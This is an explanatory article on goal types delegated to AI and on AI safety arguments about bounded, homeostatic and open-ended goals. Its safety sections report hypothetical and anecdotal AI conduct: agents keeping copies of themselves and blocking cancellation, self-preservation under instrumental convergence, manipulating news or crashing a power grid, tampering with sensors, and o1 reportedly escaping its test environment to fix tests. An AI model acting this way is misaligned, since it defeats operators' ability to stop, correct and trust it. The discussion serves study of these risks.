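# Achievement, maintenance and maximization goals in work delegated to AI

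## Goals that finish, goals that hold and goals without a ceiling

The goals people give an AI system differ in how, or whether, they end. An achievement goal is met once, when a stated condition becomes true, such as when a contract is signed or a bug is fixed. A maintenance goal is to keep a stated condition true over a period, such as keeping a website online. A maximization goal is to get as much of a quantity as possible, with no level that counts as enough. Minimizing a quantity, such as a cost, is the same kind of goal with the sign reversed.

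Software engineers were using a version of this distinction by 1993, and researchers on agent programming also adopted it. In delegated work, the type of goal determines when the person who gave it can call the work done and whether more effort by the agent would still improve anything.

### One server hall, three instructions

Suppose an AI system manages a hall of servers. The operator might tell it to move every customer's data and programs from the old machines to new ones, to keep the air between 18 and 27 °C, or to cut the hall's energy cost as far as possible.

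Success in the migration is a state of affairs: the last customer is running on a new machine and the old ones stand empty. The operator can check this at a particular moment, and after that the matter is closed. Effort before that moment brings it nearer. Effort after it buys nothing. (A migration can of course go faster or slower, or with more or fewer outages, but those are further goals, which the operator has not stated.)

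The job of keeping the temperature in range is never finished unless the instruction has an end date, even if the air has been in range all month. A single accurate reading of 29 °C is enough to show failure. More effort helps only when the air has left the range or is about to, because 22 °C satisfies the instruction no better than 24 °C. The job still takes continuous work, because servers give off heat all the time and somebody or something has to keep removing it.

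This goal has no ceiling because the operator hasn't specified a bill that would be low enough, even though the bill can't fall below zero. The operator can compare this month's bill with last month's, or with that of a similar hall, and a lower bill is always better. An agent that has already cut the cost by 30 percent has as much reason to look for another 1 percent as it had on the first day. Hardly anyone would give this instruction without conditions, because the agent could bring the bill to zero by switching the hall off.

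All three are cases of delegation, in which a person states what should come about and leaves the agent to work out how. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), defines an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment to meet its "delegated objectives". One of its simplest examples is a thermostat, whose delegated goal is to maintain the temperature of a room and whose only actions are heat on and heat off. The band from 18 to 27 °C is a target range, meaning the values that count as acceptable for a maintained variable. A regulator is whatever acts to keep the variable in that range, whether a thermostat, an AI system or a technician with a fan. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

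*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines a goal as an agent's attitude that represents the courses of events the agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The effort separates a goal from a specification. A line in a lease that sets the air temperature at 18 to 27 °C is a specification, and it becomes someone's goal when they act on it.

### Generating, restricting and comparing behaviour

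The fullest early classification comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a planned system should do and why. Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas published it in 1993 as part of a method called KAOS, and van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, summarizes it. The classification goes by the pattern over time that a goal prescribes:

- Achieve goals require some property to hold in some future state, and cease goals require it to stop holding. Both generate behaviour.
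- Maintain goals require a property to hold in every future state, and avoid goals require it to hold in none, in each case unless some other stated property holds. Both restrict behaviour.
- Optimize goals compare behaviours, and favour those that do better on some property without a clear-cut test.

In the server hall, completing the migration is an achieve goal and ending all traffic to the old machines is a cease goal. Keeping the air temperature in range is a maintain goal, though one could also phrase it as avoiding any temperature outside that range. Cutting the energy cost is an optimize goal.

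"Restrict" can mislead here because it describes which histories of the hall are acceptable but conveys little about how much work it takes to stay among them. In *Where do Goals Come from*, Regev and Wegmann (2005) rebuild the classification on ideas from cybernetics and stress that a variable does not stay within its bounds by itself. On their account, a maintenance goal corresponds to a norm, a state that a system tries to preserve, and an achievement goal often corresponds to a single corrective action that serves the norm. The system starts the action when it judges that a variable has drifted, or will drift, past an acceptable threshold, and the achievement goal is met once the variable is back within bounds. Holding the hall below 27 °C would then consist largely of meeting a succession of small achievement goals, such as cooling one overheated aisle, while the norm stays in force.

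The optimize class is treated less consistently than the others. *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) lists four patterns for goals (maintain, avoid, achieve and cease) and leaves out optimize. GBRAM, another method that Regev and Wegmann review, works mainly with achievement and maintenance goals. It puts verbs such as "improve" and "increase" under achievement, but its example of a high-level business goal is "Corporate profits maximized", which no event could complete.

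Van Lamsweerde connects optimize goals to soft goals, which are goals whose satisfaction can't be established in a clear-cut way. His worked example is a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. The rules that a train must stay below the speed limit of its track segment and keep more than its worst-case stopping distance behind the train in front are maintain goals, and each gets an exact formula. Minimizing development costs and minimizing the distance between trains are soft goals. For these, the analyst records only which goals support or conflict with which others, and uses those links to choose between designs.

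The label "soft" fits "happy customers" better than it fits an energy bill. A meter can measure the hall's consumption precisely, but the goal includes no level of consumption that would count as success. Regev and Wegmann suggest that a soft goal is in essence a maintenance goal if nobody can even say when its pursuit has ended. That seems right for customer satisfaction, where there is a familiar level to preserve, but not for cutting costs as far as possible, which has no such level.

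### Eventually, always, and what neither can express

Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in some final state, and a maintenance goal as one that must be true in every state the agent visits. A robot might have to deliver coffee and a banana to someone (achievement) without making a mess or hurting anyone (maintenance). Wooldridge and colleagues give similar definitions in terms of sets of states, where the agent succeeds at an achievement task if it can force its environment into any one of a set of good states, and at a maintenance task if it avoids every one of a set of bad states.

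Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, makes the contrast exact. In its linear form a history is a sequence of states, one after another, and each formula is either true or false of a given history. Following van Riemsdijk and colleagues, with φ standing for any condition:

- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is an achievement goal: φ holds in at least one state from now on.
- □φ, "always φ", is a maintenance goal: φ holds in every state from now on.
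- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is a maintenance goal with an end: φ holds until some other condition ψ comes true.

For the server hall, "eventually every customer is on a new machine" has the form ◇φ, and "always 18 ≤ temperature ≤ 27" has the form □φ. The formulas also explain why the operator could judge the two goals so differently. One good state proves ◇φ, but no period of failure, however long, refutes it, because the migration might still finish later. One bad state refutes □φ, but no finite record of good behaviour proves it. Real instructions usually add a time limit, such as "by Friday" or "until the lease ends", after which it is definite whether either kind of goal was met.

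Linear temporal logic cannot express the goal "spend as little as possible on energy". A formula in this logic is true or false of one history taken alone, but whether a bill is the lowest possible depends on all the other histories the agent might have brought about. A threshold can be written as a formula, such as "eventually the year's bill comes in under €80,000", but it does not distinguish a bill of €79,000 from one of €60,000, and the owner would much rather have the smaller one. Any other threshold has the same problem.

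Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow, in principle, any property that picks out a set of histories to serve as a goal, so a maximization goal could be recast as membership in the set of cheapest attainable histories. But then nobody can tell whether the agent has succeeded without knowing the lowest attainable bill. Worse, a year that misses the optimum by one euro fails in the same sense as a year in which the cooling ran at full power for no reason. The recast goal therefore omits the owner's preference for saving each additional euro. Achievement and maintenance goals only sort histories into satisfied and unsatisfied, so they cannot represent a maximization goal that ranks histories at more than two levels.

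The usual way to rank outcomes is with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate this with Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and vanish at random. The utility of a run is the share of holes the agent filled. A run that scores 0.6 is better than one that scores 0.5, but neither is a success or a failure. A pass-or-fail task is the special case in which the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

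When an agent is unsure what its plans will lead to, it can compare them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of a plan's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one cooling plan will certainly cost €80,000 over the year, and another has even odds of costing €60,000 or €95,000. If utility is cost with a minus sign, the safe plan has an expected utility of −80,000 and the gamble −77,500, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the gamble. To make this comparison, it needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Poole and Mackworth call a preference that includes this information cardinal. An ordinal preference gives only the order, for example that Sam likes cappuccino best, then black coffee, then tea.

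### Mixed cases

Most instructions turn out to combine more than one type of goal once somebody works out the details. Van Lamsweerde takes the achieve goal that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block and breaks it down into cases. The breakdown needs an easily overlooked maintain goal that the train stays on its current block until it reaches the next. The migration is a job that finishes, but the agent must likewise keep each customer's data available on the old machine until the new one takes over.

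A weekly report is a repeated achievement goal. Each report is a goal that closes on delivery, and polishing it afterwards gains nothing, but the series never closes. The logical condition is that whenever a week begins, a report arrives within seven days. This is close to what Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a reactive maintenance goal, where the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. They write it as □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ is false, φ eventually becomes true again. That is logically equivalent to requiring φ to hold again and again without end, which is a repeated achievement with no deadline. A hall that spent every August at 35 °C and recovered each September would satisfy this formula. A usable version needs a time limit on the repair, like the seven days for the report.

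"Sell €1 million this year" is an achievement goal, even though sales could always be higher, because sales beyond €1 million add nothing to it. Progress towards such a goal can still be measured. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, note that BDI agents, programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, typically treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. They build on earlier work that gave each achievement goal a measure of progress and a minimum value at which it counts as fully satisfied. With sales as the measure, a salesperson who has sold €700,000 is 70 percent of the way, and the goal is met at €1 million. If the salesperson instead earns commission on every sale, with no upper limit, the salesperson has a maximization goal. The difference is whether anything beyond the target still counts. That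 is worth checking in an instruction like "cut the energy bill", which might have no stopping point, whereas "cut the energy bill by 10 percent" stops at 10 percent.

The most common sensible instruction for the hall is probably to use the least energy that keeps the air between 18 and 27 °C. This is constrained optimization, which means minimizing or maximizing one quantity while keeping others within limits. Any history that stays within the temperature range is acceptable, and the best of these uses the least energy. This rules out switching off the cooling if the air would overheat. Switching off the servers as well might still satisfy the instruction, so the operator also needs to require that they stay in service. The train system has the same structure, since minimizing the distance between trains is sensible only if the worst-case stopping distance sets a lower limit.

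Combining the two goals also changes how the agent treats the range. An agent that only has to keep the air within limits has no reason to prefer 26 °C to 20 °C, and it can leave a comfortable margin. If the agent also has to reduce cost, it can save money by using up that margin, to the extent that warmer air is cheaper to supply. It will then tend to run the hall close to 27 °C, which leaves the least room for a failed fan or a faulty sensor.

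## Four views on which goals to hand to AI

Writers on AI disagree about which of the three kinds of goal to delegate, and most take one of four positions. Some would delegate bounded tasks and as little else as possible. Others would model AI on living things, which keep many variables near healthy levels at once. A third group expects competition to lead people to give AI open-ended goals, whether or not that is wise. A fourth doubts that the choice matters much, because a capable agent could have reason to seek resources and certainty in pursuit of almost any goal.

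The four views overlap. The view about competition is a forecast, so someone can believe it and still wish that people delegated only bounded tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI risk research, has supplied arguments for three of them.

### Bounded tasks

In the mid-2010s, people discussing very capable AI often pictured a single rational agent that improves itself and pursues its goals across the whole world. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts instead from the services people build AI systems to perform, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. He expects AI to take over more and more of these services, including developing new AI systems, until together they cover everything a general intelligence could do. No single system needs its own plans for the world. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism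 movement, he described AI systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

Machine translation is his standard example. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and geophysics, but its task would still end once the text was translated.

Drexler claims both that bounded tasks are common and that they are safe to delegate. He writes that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded in scope and duration. He includes the work of running other services, such as asking users what they need, configuring a system, checking its quality and upgrading it. People want each of these done without undue cost or delay.

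Drexler's hardest case is biomedical research. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers would hardly treat "curing cancer" as one job for one system. Real research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, comparing proposals and allocating money, and the law already requires human oversight of much of it.

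Drexler makes a good case that people could divide their work into short jobs, but a weaker one that they will. The operator of the server hall could divide a year of cooling into 365 one-day jobs, but may well prefer to give one instruction and forget about it.

Drexler's case for safety uses the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom put forward in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book warning about advanced AI. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler points out that this allows a brilliant system to have a small goal just as it allows the terrible goal that Bostrom's readers tend to worry about. If a task ends soon, an agent wastes effort and gains nothing on balance by gathering resources or making itself hard to switch off. Developers can also train such behaviour away. They select systems for low cost as well as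 quality, and off-task activity adds to a system's cost.

Either claim could be true without the other. Most work might consist of bounded tasks that agents still pursue to excess, or bounded tasks might be safe but make up only a small part of the work worth automating.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns safety alone. He published much of his alignment work on the website Arbital, whose page *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The maximization goal "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition. A task is also more limited than an achievement goal, which can end at a definite moment but take unlimited effort before then. The limits must apply to the agent's components too. If one component works to improve memory efficiency as far as possible,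 the system contains a maximization goal that nobody assigned to it.

To illustrate the engineering problem, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of a system that should paint all cars pink without filling every place it could ever reach with pink cars. A system that carries out a series of such orders differs from what Bostrom called a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that the task-based system might be easier to make safe, partly because it can ask its user questions before and during the work. Asking questions helps only if the system notices that an instruction is ambiguous.

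Drexler thinks some requests would make AI services unsafe. He imagines a learning system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that prices will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall. He also expects organizations that use AI services to keep seeking resources and better technology, however modest each service is.

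### Steady states

Animals' bodies keep water, temperature, energy and much else near the levels at which they function, which biologists call homeostasis. Some AI safety researchers think this is a better model for an AI system's goals than a score that can always rise. The agent they propose would have many homeostatic objectives at once, each with a best value and a penalty for being above or below it.

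The case for homeostatic objectives begins with human needs. Too much food harms the eater's own nutrition, apart from its cost or what other people go without. A designer who represents such a need as a quantity to maximize has therefore described it wrongly, and an agent that optimizes that description will do damage even if it has no side effects. Asking the agent to stop at "good enough" only partly fixes this. An agent told only to keep the server hall below 27 °C can let the air fall to 5 °C, while one with a homeostatic objective would warm it up again.

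One simple reward for such an agent gives every objective a target, a measured value and a weight *w*:

$$\text{reward} = -\sum_i w_i(\text{target}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2$$

The highest possible reward is zero, when every variable is on its target. Squaring penalizes large deviations disproportionately. With a weight of 1 and a target of 22 °C, cooling the air from 28 to 27 °C raises the reward by 11, from −36 to −25, while cooling it from 23 to 22 °C raises it by only 1. If the humidity is five points from its own target, with the same weight, the first point of correction raises the reward by 9, so the agent should work on the humidity instead of the last degree. Without the squaring, every degree and every point would count the same, and the agent would have no reason to prioritize the variable furthest from its target.

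(This reward differs slightly from the operator's original instruction, which treated 22 and 24 °C as equally good. A designer could restore that by setting the penalty to zero throughout the target range.)

Because the reward can't rise above zero, the agent can gain only a limited amount from each objective. Once the hall's temperature is right, taking over a power station wouldn't improve it, and would probably push other variables, such as spending or disturbance to the surroundings, far from their targets. When everything is near its target, the agent can stop acting until something changes. In the hall it wouldn't stop for long, but it would be doing upkeep instead of looking for further improvements.

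Supporters also expect an agent like this to accept correction more readily. If the operator moves the target from 22 to 24 °C, the agent loses little by giving up the old target, whereas an agent that maximizes a single quantity may lose everything it could have gained by continuing.

Some goals have no natural upper target. Money is an obvious example, because people can save it for needs they don't have yet. For these goals, supporters of homeostatic objectives borrow the idea of diminishing returns from economics, where each further unit adds less value than the one before. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, going from €1 million to €2 million is worth as much as going from €2 million to €4 million. The agent never has enough, but the next euro matters less and less compared with everything else. Safety checks also need diminishing returns, since an agent that could never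 be sure enough that it had done no harm might use all its resources on checking.

One objection is that a moderate agent could build an immoderate one. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and gives itself a small penalty for every bit of effort. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that takes too much effort. But it could copy its own program, delete the effort penalty, and let the copy guard the bin forever. Defenders answer that the copy's actions count against the plan if the original agent is accountable for them, and that the agent's other objectives also count against the fortress. This answer depends on those objectives including whatever the copy might damage.

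Supporters acknowledge other weaknesses. Somebody has to choose sensible targets, and a wrong target can make the agent harm a variable that was fine before. The squared penalty also grows without limit, so a variable that is far enough out of range outweighs everything else, and a hostile person could steer the agent by creating an emergency. If developers of maximizing agents don't hold back, the moderate agents may end up with less money and influence than their rivals. Language models have also failed tests of this kind of balancing, so current technology doesn't produce it automatically.

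### Open-ended goals and competition

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called this a tool, in contrast to an agent, which calculates the best action and then carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that tools will lose to agents.

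The economic argument is that as AI gets better, a firm gains more by removing the people who check and approve what the AI proposes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a person's review takes half the time needed to reach a trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

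People may also stop contributing anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

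Advice is a substitute for what people want. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and an investor who asks which share to hold for a few microseconds would rather have "a money pump".

The technical argument is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from a hundredth dog. If it can request pictures of cats, it improves faster with less data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting moves from records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that weren't in those records. Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which situations acting doesn't help, and enough time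 to benefit from exploring.

Language models complicate the technical argument because they acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, without acting on anything. Gwern, however, sees GPT-3 as a sign that a system built as a tool may not remain one, since this OpenAI language model became good at imitating agents after training only to predict text.

All of this concerns acting without a person in the loop, which an agent can do with any kind of goal, including a bounded one such as migrating the hall's customers and then stopping. Open-ended goals are a further step, but the reasoning about bottlenecks also supports them, because somebody has to specify each bounded task, check the result and think of the next one. If the agent needs two minutes to adjust the cooling and the operator needs eight to review the adjustment and choose another, even an infinitely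 fast agent would only shorten the cycle from ten minutes to eight. An operator who tells the agent to "keep lowering the bill" removes those eight minutes as well. Firms also compete on profit and cost, for which no level is enough, and the money pump is a maximization goal from the start.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a recent restatement of this view. It adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. The evidence is two anecdotes, including one about o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page's commercial argument, that laboratories build agents because users want them and because it makes business sense, is close to Gwern's.

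Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. Drexler also concedes part of the argument, since he expects people to give AI direct control in financial trading and missile guidance, where slow decisions lose. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among those quickly. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

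The arrival of AI agents is consistent with both forecasts. Drexler counted task-focused agents among his AI services, so an agent that fixes a software bug and stops fits his account as well as Gwern's. The case for Drexler's forecast would be weaker if people began letting agents choose their own tasks, and the case for Gwern's would be stronger if firms that did so outcompeted those that didn't.

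### Modest goals and large means

Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. This is an achievement goal, because a single correct proof would complete it, yet the outcome is as bad as anything a maximization goal could produce.

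Steve Omohundro had made the underlying argument in 2008. As Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, summarizes the literature, Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" in goal-directed systems, and both he and Bostrom treated resources as useful for a great many ends. Such intermediate aims are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom's claim that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. His list has five entries:

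- Self-preservation, because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, because an agent whose goal has changed will stop pursuing the old one.
- Cognitive enhancement, because a more intelligent agent finds better plans.
- Technological perfection, because better tools make more plans feasible.
- Resource acquisition, because money, energy and materials are useful for almost anything.

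The argument does not depend on an ambitious final goal. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead to the subgoal of turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. An agent could adopt that subgoal without valuing the machinery for itself if it judged plans solely by how well they served the goal.

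In the server hall, an agent that acts only to raise the probability of completing the migration by Friday has reason to reserve spare machines, keep a copy of itself on one of them and prevent anybody from cancelling the job on Thursday. An agent that has to keep the air in range for ten years has reason to guard against fuel shortages, equipment failures and attempted shutdowns for that whole period. On this argument, a maintenance goal might be more dangerous than a short achievement goal, even though it involves nothing to maximize.

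An agent may keep working even after it has met its goal. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, a broomstick told to fill one cauldron keeps pouring because each extra bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. The suggested fix is to keep the goal but change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result passes a set threshold, so it can fill the cauldron and stop.

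Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of advanced AI rather than treat them as faults to eliminate. He bases this on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that an end can come about only if certain conditions are in place. People impose ends on AI systems through design, training and use, and some instrumental goals come with those ends. Others may arise when training, user requests and infrastructure interact in ways nobody intended, and removing an ambitious end would not prevent these.

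Philosophers including David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow, and some AI researchers, have questioned how much this kind of reasoning establishes. It leaves several gaps between the premise that resources help with most goals and the conclusion that capable agents will try to seize them.

Bostrom applied his thesis to a wide range of final goals but not all, and his argument for self-preservation covers only goals that concern the future. Drexler thinks this exempts many systems, such as Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Fourie likewise writes about goals that a system pursues "over extended horizons".

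A resource can also be useful without being worth acquiring. Buying a second data centre might raise the chance of a successful migration from 99.0 to 99.1 percent. An agent whose only concern is avoiding failure would buy it. An agent that also has to stay within a budget, or whose operator might stop the job on discovering the purchase, might well decide against it. The argument therefore needs a premise about what else the agent takes into account and whether it could carry out the larger plan without being stopped.

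Another doubt is whether the formal theorems apply to the goals people actually instil in AI. The theorems show that keeping options open is the best policy for many possible objectives, but developers don't pick objectives at random. A very high proportion of possible goals could reward power even if few of the goals people instil do. Forecasting from the theorems therefore requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

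It isn't clear what giving an AI system a goal amounts to. Suppose developers reward a system for solving mathematical problems in an environment where it can only think about them. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, or the narrower goal of solving them by thinking. People's goals are mostly of the narrower kind. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be more certain of getting one, but people rarely think of doing this, because the goal "get a coffee" includes unspoken assumptions about reasonable ways to get it. An AI system's goals might include similar assumptions.

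However, some valuable work requires the kind of goal that Bostrom's thesis applies to. A firm that wants AI to do a chief executive's job needs it to choose between actions by their effects years later. Evolution never selected people for making plans that span centuries, yet some people make them, which is some warning that AI might also plan further ahead than its training selected for. Fourie acknowledges that empirical evidence about instrumental goals remains limited. The argument gives good reason to expect an incentive to pursue such goals in agents that optimize hard over long periods and take few other downsides into account, but it doesn't establish how many real systems fit that description.

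### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether the agent stops. Drexler and Yudkowsky both rely on tasks that end. This protects people only if the program drops a goal once it has met it. Preferably, it also drops a goal that has become impossible or that its owner no longer wants. A programmer can write these behaviors into an agent or leave them out.

An agent whose goal has a stopping point may still not stop if it maximizes the probability of success. The three kinds of goal may therefore differ little once each is written as a utility function and an agent optimizes it. If so, how an agent chooses between plans deserves more attention than which kind of goal it has.

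The case for maintenance goals depends on how much an agent must do to keep a state steady. An agent that rarely has to act needs few resources and little freedom of action. If the disturbances are many and varied, however, the agent needs an equally wide range of responses, and even a modest target could justify giving it a great deal of control.

Measurement is another problem, because the operator wants cool air but the agent receives a number from a sensor. An agent that pursues the number could succeed by tampering with the sensor, whether it was told to reach a value once, hold it or push it as low as possible. A homeostatic objective offers no obvious protection, because a false reading of 22 °C would score perfectly.

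Experience with deployed systems should help to test these views. If bounded and homeostatic goals are safer in practice, AI that keeps industrial plants within limits should have a better safety record than algorithms that maximize engagement or revenue, and language-model agents should behave differently under different kinds of goal. Bostrom's argument implies a smaller difference, but mainly for agents capable enough to find and carry out the larger plans, so a good record from weak systems would not refute it.

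Deadlines, budgets and other resource caps are an easy way to turn almost any goal into a bounded job, which would be very convenient for Drexler's purposes. But a cap on the agent's own time and money may not limit the effects of what it does with them, and the agent may have reason to get around the cap.

Finally, Drexler and Gwern disagree about which kind of work is most valuable to delegate. People who delegate only tasks with a clear end give up little if most valuable work already comes in that form. They give up much more if the largest gains come from instructions like "keep lowering the bill", and competitors then have a reason to delegate those goals as well.

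## When agent programs stop pursuing a goal

Since the late 1980s, many programmers of software agents have used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design to decide when a program should give up a goal. A BDI program stores three kinds of information separately. Beliefs are statements about the world that the program currently treats as true, such as "customer 12 is on an old machine". Desires, which most authors call goals, are states the program should bring about or preserve. Intentions are goals the program has adopted, along with plans for reaching them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three as the agent's information, motivation and deliberation.

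The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention is a partial plan a person is committed to carrying out, rather than just a strong desire. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) turned his account into a formal logic. A committed agent doesn't have to reconsider everything at every moment, but it needs a way to tell when the commitment is over.

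A BDI agent repeatedly reads its sensors and messages, updates its beliefs, chooses a goal, and looks for a suitable plan in a library that a programmer has usually written in advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual parts of such a plan: a trigger, a context in which the plan applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. In the server hall, the goal of moving a customer might trigger a plan that applies if the new machine has enough free space. Its body would copy the data, redirect the traffic and check the result.

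### An achievement goal from start to finish

In the goal architecture of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition. The agent drops the goal as soon as it believes either condition is true.

Suppose the operator asks the agent on Monday to get every customer onto a new machine. The agent adopts the goal, which starts out suspended, meaning the agent isn't working on it yet. When the agent activates the goal, it picks a plan and begins. On Tuesday a cooling unit fails, so the agent suspends the migration along with the half-finished plan, deals with the cooling, and then resumes where it left off. If the plan has stopped working in the meantime, perhaps because the machine it was copying to has broken, the agent discards the plan but keeps the goal and finds another plan. On Thursday the agent comes to believe that the last customer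 has moved, so it drops the goal.

Finishing a plan doesn't complete an achievement goal. If the plan finishes and customer 12 is still on an old machine, the agent makes a new plan. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, contrast this with a perform goal, which succeeds when one of its plans finishes. As a perform goal, "Run the migration script" would count as done even if the script left a dozen customers on old machines.

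Someone else can also make the success condition true. In an example from Thangarajah and colleagues, three robots search for survivors of an air crash. A robot called Alpha interrupts its search to help another, Bravo, carry a survivor to the base. Before Alpha arrives, Bravo reports that the survivor is already there. Alpha abandons the goal of helping and goes back to its search.

Subgoals need a stopping rule too, because an agent might otherwise go on reserving spare machines for a migration that has finished. Bordini and colleagues designed an agent that keeps each intention as a stack, with the original goal at the bottom and the subgoals that serve it above. The agent checks the stack from the bottom up, and when it finds a goal that has been achieved, it removes that goal and everything above it. These checks take computing time on every cycle, but the designers accept this because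 the checks prevent unnecessary actions.

### Reasons to give up

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives the best-known account of commitment in this field. Cohen and Levesque wanted to make explicit when an agent can drop its goals, and their central notion is the persistent goal. According to the online overview *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

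An agent committed in this way ignores every other reason to stop, and Rao and Georgeff call its commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativized commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes that a further condition specified by the designer has been met.

Rao and Georgeff made the degree of commitment something a designer can choose. A set of notes on *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* summarizes the three strategies:

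- Under blind commitment, the agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also drops an intention that it no longer believes it can achieve.
- Under open-minded commitment, it also drops an intention that it no longer desires.

Suppose a fire destroys the only copy of one customer's data. A blindly committed agent keeps trying to move the data, while a single-minded one gives up. If the operator instead cancels the project on Wednesday, the single-minded agent continues because the migration is still possible. The open-minded agent stops, provided that the cancellation changes the agent's own desires. A programmer who wants the operator to be able to call off the work therefore has to link those desires to the operator's, for instance by making the agent's commitment conditional on the operator still wanting the migration.

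An agent can also stop too early. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, give the example of a digital assistant that books a meeting. If this is an achievement goal, it ends once the meeting is in everyone's calendar. If an important participant then drops out, nothing prompts the assistant to find another time. The user wanted the assistant to book the meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place. Dastani and colleagues call this an "achieve then maintain" goal and show how to build it from an achievement goal and a maintenance goal. The migration may need the same kind of goal, since a customer's new machine could break down the day after the agent closes the job.

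### Maintenance goals, before and after a violation

An agent keeps a maintenance goal even while the goal's condition is true. In the simplest version that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, the agent activates the goal when it believes the condition is false, suspends it again once a plan has finished and the condition is true, and has no rule for dropping it. This is the reactive reading; on the proactive reading, the agent also predicts violations of the condition and tries to prevent them.

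Thangarajah and colleagues combine the two in the form maintain(*C*, π, *R*, *P*, *S*, *F*). For the server hall, a programmer might fill it in like this:

- *C*, the condition to maintain, is that the air is between 18 and 27 °C.
- π, the prediction mechanism, is a model that forecasts the temperature for the next half hour.
- *R*, the recovery goal, is to bring the air back into range.
- *P*, the preventive goal, is to have a spare cooling unit running.
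- *S*, the success condition, is that the lease on the hall has ended.
- *F*, the failure condition, is that the hall has permanently lost its power supply.

At 2:00 the air is at 24 °C, but a customer has started a large computation and the model forecasts 28 °C by 2:20. *C* is still true. The agent adopts *P*, starts the spare unit and drops *P*, and the maintenance goal returns to its waiting state. At 4:00 a fan fails without warning and the air reaches 28 °C. *C* is now false, so the agent adopts *R* and drops it when the air is back in range.

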